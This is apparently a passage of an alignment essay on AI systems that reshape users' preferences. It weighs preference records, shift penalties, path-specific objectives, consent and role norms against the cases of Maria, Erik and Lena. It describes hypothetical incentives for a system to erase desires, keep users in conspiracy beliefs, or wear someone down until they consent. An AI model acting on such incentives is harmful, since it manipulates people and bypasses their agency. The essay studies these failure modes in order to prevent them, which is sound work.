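One simple proposal is to record people's preferences at the start and use that record from then on. Erasing Maria's wish then gains the system nothing, because the record still contains the wish and she still has no house. Antifrustrationists who agree with Wessels that lost desires count might even think this is the more accurate way to score her life.

The record also still contains Erik's craving after he has lost it. If these two desires are the only ones that count, the scores are:

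| What happens to Erik | Craving for alcohol | Wish to lose the craving | Recorded frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unmet (6) | Unmet (8) | 14 |
| He gets a drink | Met | Unmet (8) | 8 |
| He loses the craving | Unmet (6) | Met | 6 |
| He loses the craving and drinks anyway | Met | Met | 0 |

The system has a reason to treat his craving for alcohol, but it would do even better by its objective if it then got him to drink alcohol he no longer wants. A recorded wish to stay sober would count against the drinking, but the system would still be trying to satisfy a craving he no longer has.

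Lena's tutor would still be choosing books about horses when she was sixteen. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They imagine a more harmful case, in which a therapy chatbot would keep encouraging Charlie's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them at first, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Updating the recorded preferences now and then might not help. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system records his preferences, the system has an incentive to keep him believing them, and he will ask for more at the next update. A system that plans past the update would also have an incentive to change Maria's wish just before it.

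### Penalizing shifts

People's preferences change anyway, so designers could instead penalize a system only when preferences change differently from how they would have without it. In the 2022 recommender simulation, Carroll and colleagues combined this proposal with the previous one. They rewarded the system equally for engagement measured by users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Random recommendations stood in for having no recommender.

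| Tastes used to value the items | Planning system without penalty | Planning system with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their tastes at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes they would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 percent, and users' tastes stayed much closer to both baselines. It also worked when the researchers trained the system on a model that had learned from records of users' choices how tastes change, which is closer to what a real platform could do. But the users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty will also discourage harmless changes that nobody thought to list as safe.

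The penalty would discourage Erik's recovery, because without the system he would have kept his craving. Suppose a frustration-minimizing system receives a penalty of *k* for each unit of desire it removes. Erasing Maria's wish reduces frustration by 4 and incurs a penalty of 4*k*, so the system will do it only if *k* is below 1. Treating Erik reduces frustration by 14 and incurs a penalty of 6*k*, so the system will treat him if *k* is below about 2.3. If *k* is between these values, the system will treat Erik and leave Maria's wish alone.

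But this works only because Maria's wish does little damage. Suppose longing for the house also keeps her awake and distracts her at work, which frustrates other desires with a total strength of 6. Erasing the wish would then reduce total frustration by 10, so the system will do it unless *k* is at least 2.5. A penalty large enough to protect her wish also stops the system from treating Erik. The penalty reflects how much a person changes and how much frustration the change removes, but not whether the person asked for it.

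Whether the baseline is reasonable for Lena depends on what would have happened without the tutor. It is reasonable if she would have found other books in a good library. But if her parents are raising her never to think about school, the baseline is a girl with no interest in school, and the system is penalized for interesting her in it. The rule would then protect the adaptive preferences that worried Nussbaum.

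### Ignoring gains from changed preferences

A penalty gives a system a reason to hold people's preferences near a baseline. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving it no reason to influence them either way. Designers mark some part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberate interference. They then estimate what this part would be like if the system took some default action, and use the estimate to score every other action. If *Z* stands for a person's preferences:

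- Ordinary objective: score action *a* by *U*(*a*, *Z* as it would be after *a*).
- Path-specific objective: score action *a* by *U*(*a*, *Z* as it would be after the default action).

An action can still affect *Z*, but the effect doesn't change its score.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, whatever the agent does. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

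A system with this objective would likewise gain nothing by erasing Maria's wish, but it could stop looking for a house if she got over the wish on her own. This improves on a permanent record of her preferences. But the system has no reason to avoid changing her by accident, so Farquhar and colleagues add that the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm.

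The researchers tested their method in a case where this condition fails. In a simulated recommender system, users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The researchers marked users' tastes as delicate but let the system try to win users' loyalty. Three versions of the method slowed but did not stop the drift in tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

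A six-year-old's tastes are probably about as unstable as tastes get. Lena's tutor would have no incentive to make her easy to please, but every book it chose would still shape her, and its objective would give it no reason to prefer one way of shaping her over another.

Erik does worse under this rule than under the penalty. The score is calculated as if he will have his craving whatever the system does, so his wish to be rid of it counts as unmet in every plan, and treating him doesn't raise the score. The rule blocks his treatment for the same reason it protects Maria. Designers could take cravings off the delicate list, but the system would then have a reason to weaken the cravings of people who never asked for that, such as drinkers who weren't trying to cut down.

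The method also needs a causal model. Farquhar and colleagues explain that when a system acts over several steps, experiments alone generally can't reveal the effects the method relies on, so designers have to use simulations or make further assumptions. Derek's case also remains a problem. Carroll and colleagues consider the method similar to natural shifts reward, which turns him into a poet because his existing ambition favours that change.

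### Legitimate change and consent

The difference between Erik and Maria is that Erik asked for the change. Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that left everyone's desires alone would violate the second requirement.

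A plausible test of whether changing a person's desire is legitimate is how far the person directs the change. Erik's treatment passes easily, but erasing Maria's wish without asking her fails. If Maria came to feel that the wish was ruining her life and asked for help to lose it, her case would pass as Erik's does, which seems right.

But if the objective still rewards the system for reducing *F*, the system has an incentive to get Maria to ask. It could keep telling her how hopeless the wish is until she asks to have it removed. This is Zinke's method of changing the higher-order preference first, and it also produces a signed form. So the request itself would have to arise legitimately. Counting only requests that people would have made without the system is too strict, because Erik might never have asked if the system hadn't told him that a treatment existed. Designers would have to distinguish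 informing someone from wearing them down, which is difficult even between people.

People can also change their minds about what they agreed to. If Alice tells her assistant to refuse her orders for unhealthy food and later orders some, both the instruction and the order are her own choices, so the assistant can't use self-direction to decide which to follow.

Lena can't give informed consent to having her tastes shaped, but they will be shaped anyway. Her parents could consent for her, but so could parents who didn't want their daughter to think about school. A rule for children needs some idea of which tastes and abilities are worth developing, or at least which options should stay open, and consent can't provide that.

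### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for a system that helps someone over a long period. Preferences come from people's values and reasons, and they change through learning, reflection, deliberate effort and adaptation to what is available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept optimizing a score for a narrow task such as planning a trip. For anything broader, they propose that a system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

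Judging an assistant by its role works fairly well in the three cases. A good estate agent's assistant tells Maria what houses cost and doesn't try to stop her wanting one. A good addiction counsellor helps Erik, and can hold him to a plan on Friday night if he agreed to this beforehand. A good teacher introduces Lena to books she wouldn't have picked, openly and deliberately changing her tastes. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health services already try to shape preferences, and that people often regard this as part of these institutions' job.

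The drawback is that someone has to decide the standards. A village where nearly everyone thinks girls needn't read might agree on a tutor that keeps girls away from books. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all the stakeholders to agree, but Nussbaum's cases suggest that people with the least power may not ask for much in a negotiation. Still, a counsellor's duty to leave Maria's wish alone would hold even if someone invented a reliable way to erase it, whereas an antifrustrationist's safeguards would weaken.

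A system also has to learn to follow a role, and if developers train it on users' approval, it may learn to please users instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a more formal safeguard, which is to build systems that can't compare some outcomes with others. Such a system ranks outcomes within one context, such as a given task, but not across different contexts, so it has no consistent motive to bring about one context rather than another.

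If each set of desires counted as a context, the system could compare Maria with and without the house while she wanted it, but it couldn't prefer that she stop wanting it. This is close to Handfield's claim that satisfied and absent desires are incommensurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build such systems at scale. A system that couldn't compare Erik with and without his craving would also, again, have no reason to treat him.

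### Developers' rules and the law

Developers already publish standards of conduct for their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It also discourages kinds of reliance on Claude that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids its models from pursuing an agenda of their own by steering users, including through psychological manipulation or hiding relevant facts. It also discourages emotional reliance on the assistant.

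Neither document lists removing a desire as a separate kind of harm, but both rules are broad enough to cover some cases of it. Wearing Maria down until she gave up the house would break Anthropic's rule, and it would also break OpenAI's if the model was pursuing its own agenda. Helping Erik at his request would break neither. The rules cover gradual changes less well. A tutor that always chose what Lena liked best could narrow her tastes without tricks or a hidden agenda. The documents also only describe how a model should behave, which doesn't guarantee that its training rewards that behaviour.

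Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is narrower. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, but only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban on systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation has the same distortion and harm requirements. The Act's preamble says that these bans shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment given with the patient's explicit consent, so Erik could still choose to be treated.

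The article protects desires only indirectly, by protecting behaviour and decisions. If a system secretly removed Maria's wish for a house and she stopped saving for one, that might count as a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. But a regulator would still have to show significant harm, and Maria could testify that she had more money in the bank and didn't want a house.
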